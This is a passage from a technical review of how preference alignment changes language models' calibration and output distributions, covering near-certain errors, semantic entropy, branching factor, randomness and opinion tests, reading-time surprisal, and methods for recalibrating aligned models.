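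Varying the cap with entropy adds little. In a test on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO left 153 near-certain errors, a fixed cap left 142 and the variable cap left 138. Still, the variable cap does not reduce accuracy, and it did better than methods applied only when the model is in use, such as warning prompts and majority votes over several answers. Those methods removed at most 8.3% of near-certain errors when required to keep 97% of the right answers.

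### Two sizes of Qwen3

Huang and colleagues compare the two Qwen3 models on PopQA to examine the effect of size. Near-certain errors rose from 58 to 680 in the 8B model, a factor of 11.7, and from 72 to 812 in the 14B model, a factor of 11.3. Huang and colleagues conclude that scaling does not reduce the problem.

The evidence is too weak for that. The larger Qwen3 model has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one. In the Gemma 3 results on MMLU-Pro, ECE fell by about 0.06 with each doubling of parameters from 4B to 27B, mostly because accuracy rose. The same trend would produce a difference of about 0.05 between the two Qwen3 models, and the observed differences are 0.03 in the main results and 0.02 on PopQA. Differences this small mean little because the paper reports an ECE of 0.400 for the aligned 8B model in one part and no higher than 0.268 in another.

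The other three pairs don't help isolate the effect of size, because they come from different families. About a tenth of near-certain answers from the aligned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were wrong, compared with about a quarter of those from Mistral-7B and both Qwen3 models. Within this range, family and training recipe matter more than size.

### Calibration over meanings

The geometric mean depends on the wording of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this with the method described earlier, which samples 50 replies, groups them by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. A second language model reduces each reply to a short answer and identifies which answers mean the same thing. For mathematics, a program compares the final numbers or expressions.

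If 35 of 50 replies name Regina in one form or another and 15 name Saskatoon, the confidence in Regina is 0.70. The model is calibrated if the largest group is right on 70% of questions with that confidence. Unlike the geometric mean, this confidence estimates the probability of a whole answer.

The team tested models with 0.5B to 72B parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. This was also true on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4-class models. Aligned models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident.

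To examine scale, the paper plots calibration error against accuracy, because developers rarely disclose enough about training to compare models in other ways. It found no correlation for base models answering directly. For overconfident models, it found little correlation beyond that imposed by the ceiling on calibration error, which is 1 minus accuracy. Gemma's multiple-choice results show the same pattern.

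They also tested their explanation that the base models are calibrated because they can predict the distribution of their own answers before they start to write. They trained small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to produce that distribution directly from the question. Where this worked well, the original model was well calibrated. It worked poorly when the model reasoned step by step, and for the 0.5B model when it had to answer in sentences. Very small models may therefore be an exception to the finding that size doesn't matter.

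### Step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics by making them underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when many replies disagreed with it. If 60% of replies to each question give the same answer and that answer is always right, the model is underconfident by 0.40. Aligned models that used chain of thought were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder, competition-level ones.

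Reasoning has a different effect on token probabilities. If $q$ is the question, $r$ a chain of reasoning and $a$ the final answer, then

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, r)$$

Agreement between samples estimates the left side. The token probability of an answer at the end of one chain is only $p(a \mid q, r)$, which tends to be close to 1 because the reasoning has already determined the answer. If 60% of chains lead to 12, and the token probability of 12 at the end of each of those chains is 0.99, the agreement is 0.60.

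*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds this split in models that process both images and text. Reasoning usually worsened the ECE of token probabilities, in one case from 0.047 to 0.200, but improved the ECE of agreement between samples in all 16 combinations of model and test. In the base models, by contrast, agreement became less well calibrated. Both results could occur if reasoning lowers agreement relative to accuracy, since this would make a calibrated model underconfident and an overconfident model better calibrated.

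Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Models that searched for evidence reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for reasoning alone.

### Semantic entropy after alignment

Semantic entropy is calculated from all of the same groups of answers, not only the largest. If $s_c$ is the share of replies in group $c$, semantic entropy is $-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$. It is 0.90 for ten replies split 6, 3 and 1, and zero for ten replies that agree. A high value should indicate a likely error.

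Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in aligned ones, barely better than chance. The base-model result fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that the spread of a base model's answers reflects its chance of being right. The aligned-model result goes further than their results on alignment, because a badly overconfident model can still give more varied answers when it is wrong.

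The figure of 0.51 may not apply to all of an aligned model's answers. The paper introduces it while discussing near-certain errors, 68% of which kept the same wrong name when the team resampled at temperature 0.7. Its detailed tests of agreement between samples, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, cover only near-certain answers. Even most of the wrong answers in that group repeat, so agreement between samples can do little to distinguish them from right ones, and a value close to 0.5 is unsurprising. If 0.51 also covers only that group, it does not show that semantic entropy fails on the many answers with confidence below 0.95.

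AUROCs from different studies may also not be directly comparable, because the studies may grade different answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) distinguishes grading the largest group of sampled answers from grading a separate answer made of the most probable tokens. In the second case, the entropy may describe uncertainty about an answer other than the one graded.

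*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) provides separate evidence that alignment can make a model's sampled answers all mean the same thing. With ten samples per TruthfulQA question, this happened on 1.0% of questions for the base Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the aligned version. Semantic entropy is always zero on such questions, so it distinguishes correct from incorrect answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Token probabilities still carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.60. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that among near-certain answers, the entropy of the final layer's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B, well above that of agreement between samples.

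How often a model's sampled answers all share one meaning depends on the model and the measurement. In Liu's main test, this happened for 40% of questions when answers were grouped by shared word pairs, and for 79% when they were grouped by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. By the stricter word-pair method, the share was 4.0% for Zephyr after DPO and 0.5% for Tülu 3 after DPO and RLVR. Drawing several answers can therefore still reveal uncertainty in some models after preference training, but a developer would have to test each model to find out.

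## What the probabilities mean where no answer is correct

Many prompts have no correct answer. A story can open in thousands of acceptable ways, and a survey question about gun laws has no correct option. In such cases, a model's probabilities are accurate only if they match some distribution, such as how often each continuation appears in text or what share of a population gives each answer. Pretraining trains the model to match text, and because people wrote the text, a base model may also come close to matching people's answers. RLHF and DPO don't train the model to match either distribution.

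### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much alignment narrows a model's choices. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token. For responses of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. The entropy of a single choice is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. An even choice among four tokens has an entropy of $\ln 4$, so its branching factor is 4. An uneven choice has a lower one because the unlikely options hardly count. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 have an entropy of 1.11 and a branching factor of 3.0. If alignment changes them to 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.41 and the branching factor to 1.5.

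Small differences in branching factor compound over a response. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 2.4 gives the same entropy as an even choice among about 40 million responses ($2.4^{20}$), while a branching factor of 1.2 gives the same entropy as an even choice among about 38.

The team sampled 50 responses to each prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, excluding the least likely tokens at each step. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and strings of random characters. Alignment typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller. At the start of a response, it could become ten times smaller, falling from about 12 to 1.2.

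Format uncertainty probably explains part of the early drop, because the aligned models received their chat templates, which show that a reply comes next.

The branching factor also tended to fall as a response went on, in both base and aligned models. When the team replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, so the decline doesn't depend on alignment. Cao and colleagues found instead that base models became more uncertain as the text got longer. The sampling method may explain the difference, since excluding unlikely tokens prevents many errors that would otherwise accumulate.

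A well-calibrated model can have a low branching factor. If the responses in an SFT dataset resemble one another, even an accurate forecast of them has low entropy. In one set of models that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and applying either DPO or PPO afterward lowered it only to 2.17.

### Alignment matters more than size

Yang and colleagues also compared the effect of alignment in the Llama models with the effects of model size, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt. For each of these, they averaged the absolute change in branching factor when nothing else varied. Alignment accounted for about 80% or more of the total on every task. Model size (8B or 13B versus 70B) was among the next most important influences for exam questions and news, but its effect was much smaller.

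This comparison leaves out the direction of each change and considers one factor at a time, so it cannot show whether alignment narrows a large model's output less than a small one's. A separate test of two OLMo-2 models suggests that it might. On story writing, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7B model, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13B model. If each percentage is relative to the previous stage, the total loss was 54% for the 7B model and 37% for the 13B model. If both are relative to the base model, the losses were 63% and 41%. The larger model kept more of its variety either way, but this is one pair of models on one task.

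### How much of the lost variety matters

Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that alignment changes less than such figures suggest. They had an aligned model write a response, then checked how the base model ranked each token. Most token choices hardly changed, and the shifts were mainly in stylistic tokens, such as those that open a reply, link its parts or add a disclaimer.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports a similar view. The base Llama-3-70B wrote responses, but whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller aligned Llama-3-8B supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early, and the branching factor then fell quickly. Evidently, the base model could already continue predictably once a response had begun in the style of an assistant. However, the smaller model may have supplied content as well as style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of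 style.

Alignment can also change a token's probability substantially without changing which token ranks first. If a base model gives its top token a probability of 0.55 and the aligned model gives the same token 0.90, the top choice is unchanged, but anyone reading the probability as a frequency would get an estimate 0.35 higher. A few early token changes can also redirect the rest of a response. Once a refusal has begun, for example, the base model may choose most of the same tokens as the aligned model.

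Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that much of the diversity lost in alignment is lost by removing poor answers and combining several answers into one. Suppose someone asks a base model five times why people cycle to work. One reply mentions exercise, another cost and a third fresh air, while the fourth is an advertisement and the fifth repeats the question. An aligned model might give nearly the same reply all five times, listing all three reasons. Its replies are much less varied, but the user has lost nothing useful.

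This is a good defence of aligned models as assistants. It is weaker where a response allows only one choice, such as a number, a move in a game or an option in a survey, because the model cannot combine several answers. It also doesn't restore the old meaning of the probabilities, because even if alignment removed only advertisements and repetition, the remaining replies would no longer occur at the same rates as in text.

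### Random numbers and simple games

Random choice is a useful test because the right distribution is known exactly. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They tested the Llama 3.1 base models at 8B and 70B, Meta's aligned versions, and three versions trained with the Tülu 3 recipe.

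Each integer should appear about 9% of the time. The base models' answers were uneven, but the aligned models diverged from a uniform distribution roughly ten times as much or more. The aligned models gave 7 far more often than any other number, and Meta's versions gave it most of the time. The version trained only with SFT was the least distorted of the aligned models. Seven was also the base models' most common answer, as expected from models of human text, since people asked for a random number favour it too. Alignment appears to have exaggerated this existing bias, and adjusting the temperature did not remove the problem.

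Size did not help. In every version, including the base model, the 70B model was further from uniform than the 8B model.

When asked for ten random integers in a row, the models used the numbers more evenly, but the aligned ones avoided repeats. Ten independent draws from eleven integers contain about three repeats on average, and all ten differ in only about one sequence in 650. Every aligned model most often produced a sequence with no repeats, while the base models most often produced three repeats, as a true random process would. Counting how often each number appears doesn't reveal this difference, and by that measure some of the aligned 70B models looked more random than their base model.

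West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program that could read their next-token probabilities. The program always countered the model's most likely move, so any predictability lowered the model's score. The table gives the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek, where it has seven places to hide.

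| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, all stages | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in all four columns. The larger base model beat the smaller one in both games, but the loss from alignment was not consistently smaller at the larger size. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap between the base model and each aligned version was at least as wide at 70B as at 8B. In hide-and-seek, the gap narrowed by 3 to 7 points from 8B to 70B for the Tülu versions but widened from 47 to 89 points for Meta's. The Tülu and Meta versions start from the same base models, so this difference must come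 from the alignment recipes.

### Opinions and population shares

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gave nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and compared the probability of each answer letter with the share of respondents who chose that option. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, typically put more than 0.99 on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rate above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within each group. The answers of OpenAI's older base model, davinci, were closer to those of the public as a whole.

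Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, extended this kind of test to 45 models and 20 datasets, covering moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality questionnaires as well as opinions. Their score is based on the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If $P$ is the distribution of human answers, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an even split over the options, then

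$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0. If people divide 70 to 30 between two options, an even split is 0.20 away from their answers. A model that predicts 60 to 40 is 0.10 away and scores 50, while one that predicts 99 to 1 is 0.29 away and scores −45, even though it favors the majority option. In practice, the team divides by the even split's average distance over the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people split evenly.

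In 13 pairs of base and aligned models, alignment improved predictions by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew (correlation −0.94), and alignment made predictions worse once the entropy of the human answers passed about 80% of its maximum. For a question with two options, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24.

However, the team used token probabilities only for the base models in these results. It asked the aligned models to write down what percentage of the group would choose each option. When it scored several aligned models on their token probabilities instead, all of them did much worse, and many scored far below zero. The harm to token probabilities is therefore larger than it appears in the main results, and it probably begins at lower levels of disagreement.

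A statistical analysis divides the effect of alignment into a gain of 6.46 points, which the team attributes mainly to better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points from lower entropy. But some of the gain may come from the difference in method, because the team asked the aligned models a different question.

Scores generally rose with size in both base and aligned models. Above about 10 billion parameters, the aligned models usually did better than their base versions, and below that they often did worse. The aligned Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 and its base version 13.3, while the aligned OLMo-2-7B scored −21.4. Larger aligned models are evidently better when asked to estimate how people answer, but their token probabilities aren't necessarily closer to population shares.

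### Reading times

Psycholinguists also use next-word probabilities to estimate how strongly a reader expects each word. The surprisal of a word is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is its probability, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. People tend to spend longer reading words with higher surprisal.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested whether alignment makes surprisal a better predictor of reading times. They first predicted the times from the length and frequency of each word and of the words just before it, then added surprisal and measured how much the fit improved. The reading times came from the Dundee Corpus, which used eye tracking, and Natural Stories, in which readers revealed the text at their own pace.

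The table shows that improvement in fit, where higher is better, and each model's perplexity on the same texts. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, so a lower value means the model predicts the text better. Each cell lists the base model's value first, then the aligned model's.

| Model | Fit, Dundee | Fit, Natural Stories | Perplexity, Dundee | Perplexity, Natural Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
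| Llama-2 7B | 10.33 / 8.97 | 6.41 / 7.07 | 76 / 153 | 45 / 64 |
| Llama-2 13B | 9.44 / 9.13 | 5.44 / 5.93 | 75 / 123 | 42 / 56 |
| Llama-2 70B | 8.21 / 8.67 | 4.51 / 5.60 | 78 / 112 | 38 / 52 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 / 11.18 | 7.61 / 8.54 | 98 / 132 | 50 / 63 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 / 9.06 | 5.35 / 5.49 | 78 / 93 | 41 / 47 |

Alignment improved the fit in eight of these ten comparisons, which seems to contradict the team's conclusion that aligned models are often worse at simulating human reading. That conclusion rests partly on other measures, such as the entropy of the next word, which fitted reading times less well after alignment in most of the Llama tests. It also rests on an adjustment for perplexity, because base models that predict text less well fit reading times better. Alignment made the models worse at predicting text, so their fit should have improved by more than it did if they followed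 the same pattern. In 32 of 34 tests, the aligned models fitted reading times less well than would be expected of base models with the same perplexity. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that alignment changes surprisal without making it especially human-like.

The perplexities measure how well each model still predicts ordinary text, and all five models got worse on both sets of texts after alignment. On the Dundee texts, alignment doubled the perplexity of Llama-2 7B, so the model gave the actual next word about half as much probability as before, taking a geometric mean. Perplexity rose by 64% for the 13B model and by 43% for the 70B model. Falcon's rose by 34% at 7B and 19% at 40B. On Natural Stories, the increase was also smaller for the larger Falcon model, but it was nearly the same at all three Llama sizes.

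This result is stronger evidence that alignment harms large models less than most of the ECE results are, because a ceiling on the error cannot explain it. The three Llama base models also had almost the same perplexity on the Dundee texts, so they started from nearly the same point. But perplexity depends on both calibration and how informative the predictions are, and the test used single sentences without a chat template. Adding an explicit instruction to predict the next word gave similar results.

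Recent comparisons with other human judgments mostly favour base models too. In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), instruction tuning weakened the correlation between surprisal and how novel people found a metaphor, except for Llama models on metaphors from real texts. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that instruction tuning consistently made models less accurate at assigning the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The tuned models could still judge grammaticality well when asked directly, just as SimBench's aligned models gave better population estimates in writing.

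Even without alignment, a model that predicts text better does not always match human expectations better. According to *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading*, smaller GPT-2 and Llama models fit reading times better than larger ones, and adjusting the temperature narrows the gap without closing it. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes the same trend. A large model has been trained on far more text than any reader has seen, so it assigns some rare words much higher probabilities than a reader would.

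### A forecast and a policy

A base model's probability is a forecast of text. After preference training, it is better understood as part of a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that sets how likely each action is. If 70% of a café's customers prefer tea and the set menu can include only one drink, the owner should choose tea every time, even though "100% tea" would be a bad forecast of what customers want.

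SFT falls between the two because it still trains the model to predict text, but only responses that developers chose as examples. This may be why the SFT model in the random-choice tests stayed closer to its base model than the other models did.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues attribute the change to the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining severely penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something that occurs in the text, so the model has to cover every common continuation. RLHF penalizes a model for giving responses that are unlikely under the target distribution, so the model can safely ignore some good responses. The direction can't be the whole explanation, because either divergence is lowest when the model matches its target exactly. The target also matters, because the reward-weighted optimum is already narrow when the KL penalty is weak.

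Under the policy interpretation, an aligned model may still have the information needed for a forecast. SimBench's aligned models could often write down a reasonable estimate of how a population would divide, even while their token probabilities concentrated on one option. A model asked for percentages has to give a forecast, while a model asked the survey question directly has to choose an answer.

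### Which uses survive

If an aligned model gives a token a probability of 0.7, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 will produce it 70% of the time, whether or not that number reflects anything about the world. For many tasks, the aligned model's narrower distribution is an advantage. Yang and colleagues tested models on science and mathematics questions with conservative sampling settings, then sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1. The accuracy of the base Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while that of the aligned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. A base model may still be better for generating variety, such as a set of different story ideas.

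The probabilities can also still be used to compare a model's own options, provided the options have the same format and a similar length. If an aligned model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.1, it will choose A eight times as often as B. These probabilities are enough to predict the model's choices or to find prompts where its options are about equally likely. But the ratio doesn't mean that A is eight times as common in text, as popular or as likely to be right.

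Researchers should test a model's probabilities before treating them as frequencies outside the model. A base model is the natural choice for estimating how common a phrase is in ordinary text, since it was trained on that task and the Llama-2 and Falcon results show how much alignment can reduce accuracy. Before using a model to estimate what people expect, a researcher should check how well that model's probabilities fit reading times or human judgments, because neither larger models nor aligned ones are reliably better.

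Estimates of population shares need the most caution. Written percentages are a better starting point than an aligned model's token probabilities, but the best of the 45 models in SimBench scored only 40.8 out of 100. SimBench also tested five leading models on specific demographic groups, and all five did worse than on the general population, especially on groups defined by religious practice. Before relying on such estimates, a researcher would need real survey answers from the group, including answers to questions on which its members disagree.

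## Recovering usable confidence from an aligned model

An aligned model's confidence is usually too high, but it may still carry most of the information it had before alignment. Trying to recalibrate it helps show how much remains. If dividing the logits by a single number restores calibration, alignment mainly changed the scale of the model's confidence. If doubtful and reliable answers still have similar confidence after rescaling, the confidence lacks information needed to tell them apart, which rescaling cannot supply.

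### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling is the standard repair. A developer takes $n$ questions with known answers and chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_{i,j}/T}}$$

Here $z_{i,j}$ is the logit of option $j$ on question $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct option. With two options, a temperature of $T$ raises the odds between them to the power $1/T$. For example, a confidence of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 reduces these to $99^{0.4}$, or about 6.3 to 1, which is a confidence of about 0.86. Odds above 1 stay above 1 at every temperature, so the top answer never changes.

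The slope of the loss shows how much a single temperature can fix. Let $m_i$ be the gap between the two options' logits, $c_i$ the confidence after rescaling, and $a_i$ either 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. At the best temperature,

$$\sum_i m_i\,(a_i - c_i) = 0$$

This is one condition on a weighted total, so unless alignment simply multiplied the logits, overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

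Temperature scaling also can't identify which of a model's answers are doubtful. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.99 on each of 200 two-option questions. It correctly answers 95 of the 100 questions about well-known facts and 60 of the 100 about obscure facts. The fitted temperature is about 3.7, which lowers every confidence to 0.775, the overall accuracy. The ECE is now zero, but the model is still equally confident about both kinds of fact. On a new test of obscure facts alone, it would be overconfident by 0.175.

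Raising the temperature can also make a model look better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy among answers above a fixed confidence threshold rose after their temperature repair. But the repair lowers every confidence, so fewer answers pass the same threshold. With two answer options, a threshold of 0.86 after the repair would select the same answers as a threshold of 0.99 before it.

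### Borrowing the base model's probabilities

Labelled questions are often scarce, and a temperature fitted to only a handful can be badly wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time has an 8% chance of answering all five questions in a sample correctly. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fit would make an overconfident model even more confident.

He and colleagues therefore fitted the temperature to the base model's probabilities instead of to the right answers. If $p_{i,j}$ is the base model's probability for an option and $q_{i,j}(T)$ the aligned model's probability after rescaling, they minimised the KL divergence

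$$\sum_i \sum_j p_{i,j} \log \frac{p_{i,j}}{q_{i,j}(T)}$$

Each question now provides a whole distribution to match instead of a single correct option. In the earlier example, alignment moved the probabilities from 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The best temperature for that question alone is about 2.4, which lowers the confidence in A from 0.90 to about 0.58.

The team tested this on Llama-2-Chat 70B with five questions from each of seven tasks. They still needed the answers to these questions, because the base model is best calibrated when its prompt contains solved examples. They arranged the five questions in all 120 possible orders, gave the first four as solved examples, and matched the two models on the last. Of the methods they compared, only this one improved calibration on every task. Fitting a temperature to the five answers made calibration worse on some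 tasks, including OpenbookQA. The fixed temperature of 2.5 from Anthropic's 2022 experiment was a strong alternative, but the best temperature differed considerably between tasks.

### Questions on which both models agree

Matching works poorly when the two models choose different answers. Suppose there are two options, and the aligned model gives A a probability of 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.40. No temperature can lower the probability of the aligned model's top answer below 0.50, so the closest match requires an infinite temperature. Many such questions raise the shared temperature, which makes the aligned model underconfident on the rest.

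Luo and colleagues showed this with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, whose temperature kept climbing when they fitted it only to questions on which the base and aligned models disagreed. They state that the best temperature for such a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the aligned model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. This claim always holds with two options, but with four it can fail if the base model's favourite is the aligned model's close second choice.

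Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), minimises the same divergence but leaves out every question on which the two models' top answers differ. On the remaining questions, the base model's confidence estimates the chance that the shared answer is right. The fit needs no labels. The table gives average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature fitted for each.

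| Aligned model | No repair | DACA | Temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.38% | 8.39% | 8.66% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.68% | 8.60% | 9.75% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.20% | 9.47% | 8.59% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.87% | 7.84% | 8.36% |

DACA did as well as labels here, but the labelled sets were small, so the comparison does not show that a base model works better than plentiful labels. Calibration error after correction is between 7.8% and 9.8% in every case, and part of it is probably sampling noise from the smaller subjects.

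The method can even use a different company's base model. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B, and GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.23% to 6.99%. With two smaller base models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it fell to about 8%. This is a little surprising because a small model's confidence reflects its own knowledge. If a stronger model chooses the same answer, the small model's confidence understates the chance that the answer is right. The fitted temperature may therefore be too high for questions on which the two models choose the same answer, and too low for the harder questions on which they differ.

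The best evidence about what alignment destroys comes from applying DACA to successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, again on MedMCQA.

| Stage | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% | 6.0% | 0.282 | 0.212 |

After the repair, the Brier score is practically the same at all three stages. This is stronger evidence than a fall in ECE alone, because the Brier score also reflects how informative the confidence is. If DPO had made doubtful answers harder to recognise, the Brier score after the repair should have been worse. On this test, DPO and RLVR seem mainly to have rescaled the model's confidence, although a gain in accuracy could hide a small loss of information.

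### Borrowing for free-text answers

Confidence is harder to recover for free-text answers, because an aligned model may give the same wrong answer every time it is sampled, as the semantic-entropy results showed. One option is to score the finished answer with the base model. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the aligned model's response to its base model and uses the average token probability as the confidence. A second version avoids running the base model by training a small projection that maps the aligned model's final internal state to the base model's, then applying the base model's output layer. Across five datasets and three model families, the methods had an average ECE 42.9% lower than the best alternatives that use no labels.

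Base-model confidence does not work everywhere. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that it did worse than agreement between repeated answers for each of five Qwen3 models and on each of five datasets. A base model's confidence may be unreliable on text that the model would rarely generate. *SupportCal* (2026) is closer to DACA. It uses pretrained reference models to weight each question, then fits a single temperature against the aligned model's own base.

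### The same temperature on another task

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a temperature fitted on one kind of text works on another. They fitted one temperature on exam questions and another on Alpaca's general instructions and responses, then measured ECE on exam questions with each.

| Model | ECE, no repair | Temperature from exam questions | ECE | Temperature from Alpaca | ECE |
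|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

The Alpaca temperature worked for OLMo, did little for Mistral and made the other two models worse. For Llama it was below 1, so it sharpened probabilities that were already too sharp for exam questions. The exam temperatures range from 1.42 to 6.44 across the models, so no single value would suit all four.

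If alignment had multiplied every logit by the same factor, and the base model had been calibrated on both kinds of text, the two temperatures would have been equal. They differ, so these conditions can't both hold. Temperature scaling is a simple correction within a task, but the temperature needed depends on the task.

### Retraining and the accuracy threshold

Retraining can do more than adjusting the temperature because it can change both the answers and how they rank by confidence. A cap on the DPO margin must be applied during alignment, whereas Xiao and colleagues retrained four models that were already aligned. They used 3,000 exam questions and applied the next-token loss only to the answer letter.

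On 2,000 further questions from the same sources, ECE fell from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, and accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's responses to the original's in 46% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. So unlike merging with the base model, the training did not obviously make the models worse assistants. Calibration likely improved because cross-entropy on exam questions teaches a model how often its exam answers are right.

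A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions. To limit the resulting overconfidence, it sorts the answers into bins after each pass and moves the confidence in each bin towards that bin's accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose from 62.3% to 83.4%, with an ECE of 9.0%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions left out of the training, accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.9%.

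Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE of the second version with a theory. Let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of exactly zero. A model with accuracy below $a^*$ can in principle become calibrated without losing accuracy, but a model above $a^*$ must lose accuracy to reach an ECE of zero. They also prove that for any accuracy $a$, some model with that accuracy has an ECE of at most $2\,|a^* - a|$. If $a^*$ were 60%, some model with 70% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.20 or less.

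The threshold exists by definition, but it only matters if real models exceed it, and nobody has measured where it lies. The proof of the bound assumes that a model can represent any probability distribution. Such a model could reproduce the answer key with complete confidence, so its threshold would be 100% and no model could exceed it. A threshold below 100% has to come from the limits of a particular network or training method, which the team leaves as an open question.

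The threshold also does not restrict corrections made after training. If a model is right on 83% of new questions, replacing every confidence with 0.83 gives an ECE of zero without lowering accuracy. The theory is therefore best read as describing what happens when developers train a network for higher accuracy, not as limiting what a user can recover.

The strength of the training seems to matter a lot. Jin and colleagues, who include several members of the earlier team, ran their own version of the retraining on four models with the same names, using a learning rate 20 times as high. The table compares ECE on exam questions in the two papers.

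| Model | Temperature, Xiao et al. | Retraining, Xiao et al. | Temperature, Jin et al. | Retraining, Jin et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.241 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.239 |
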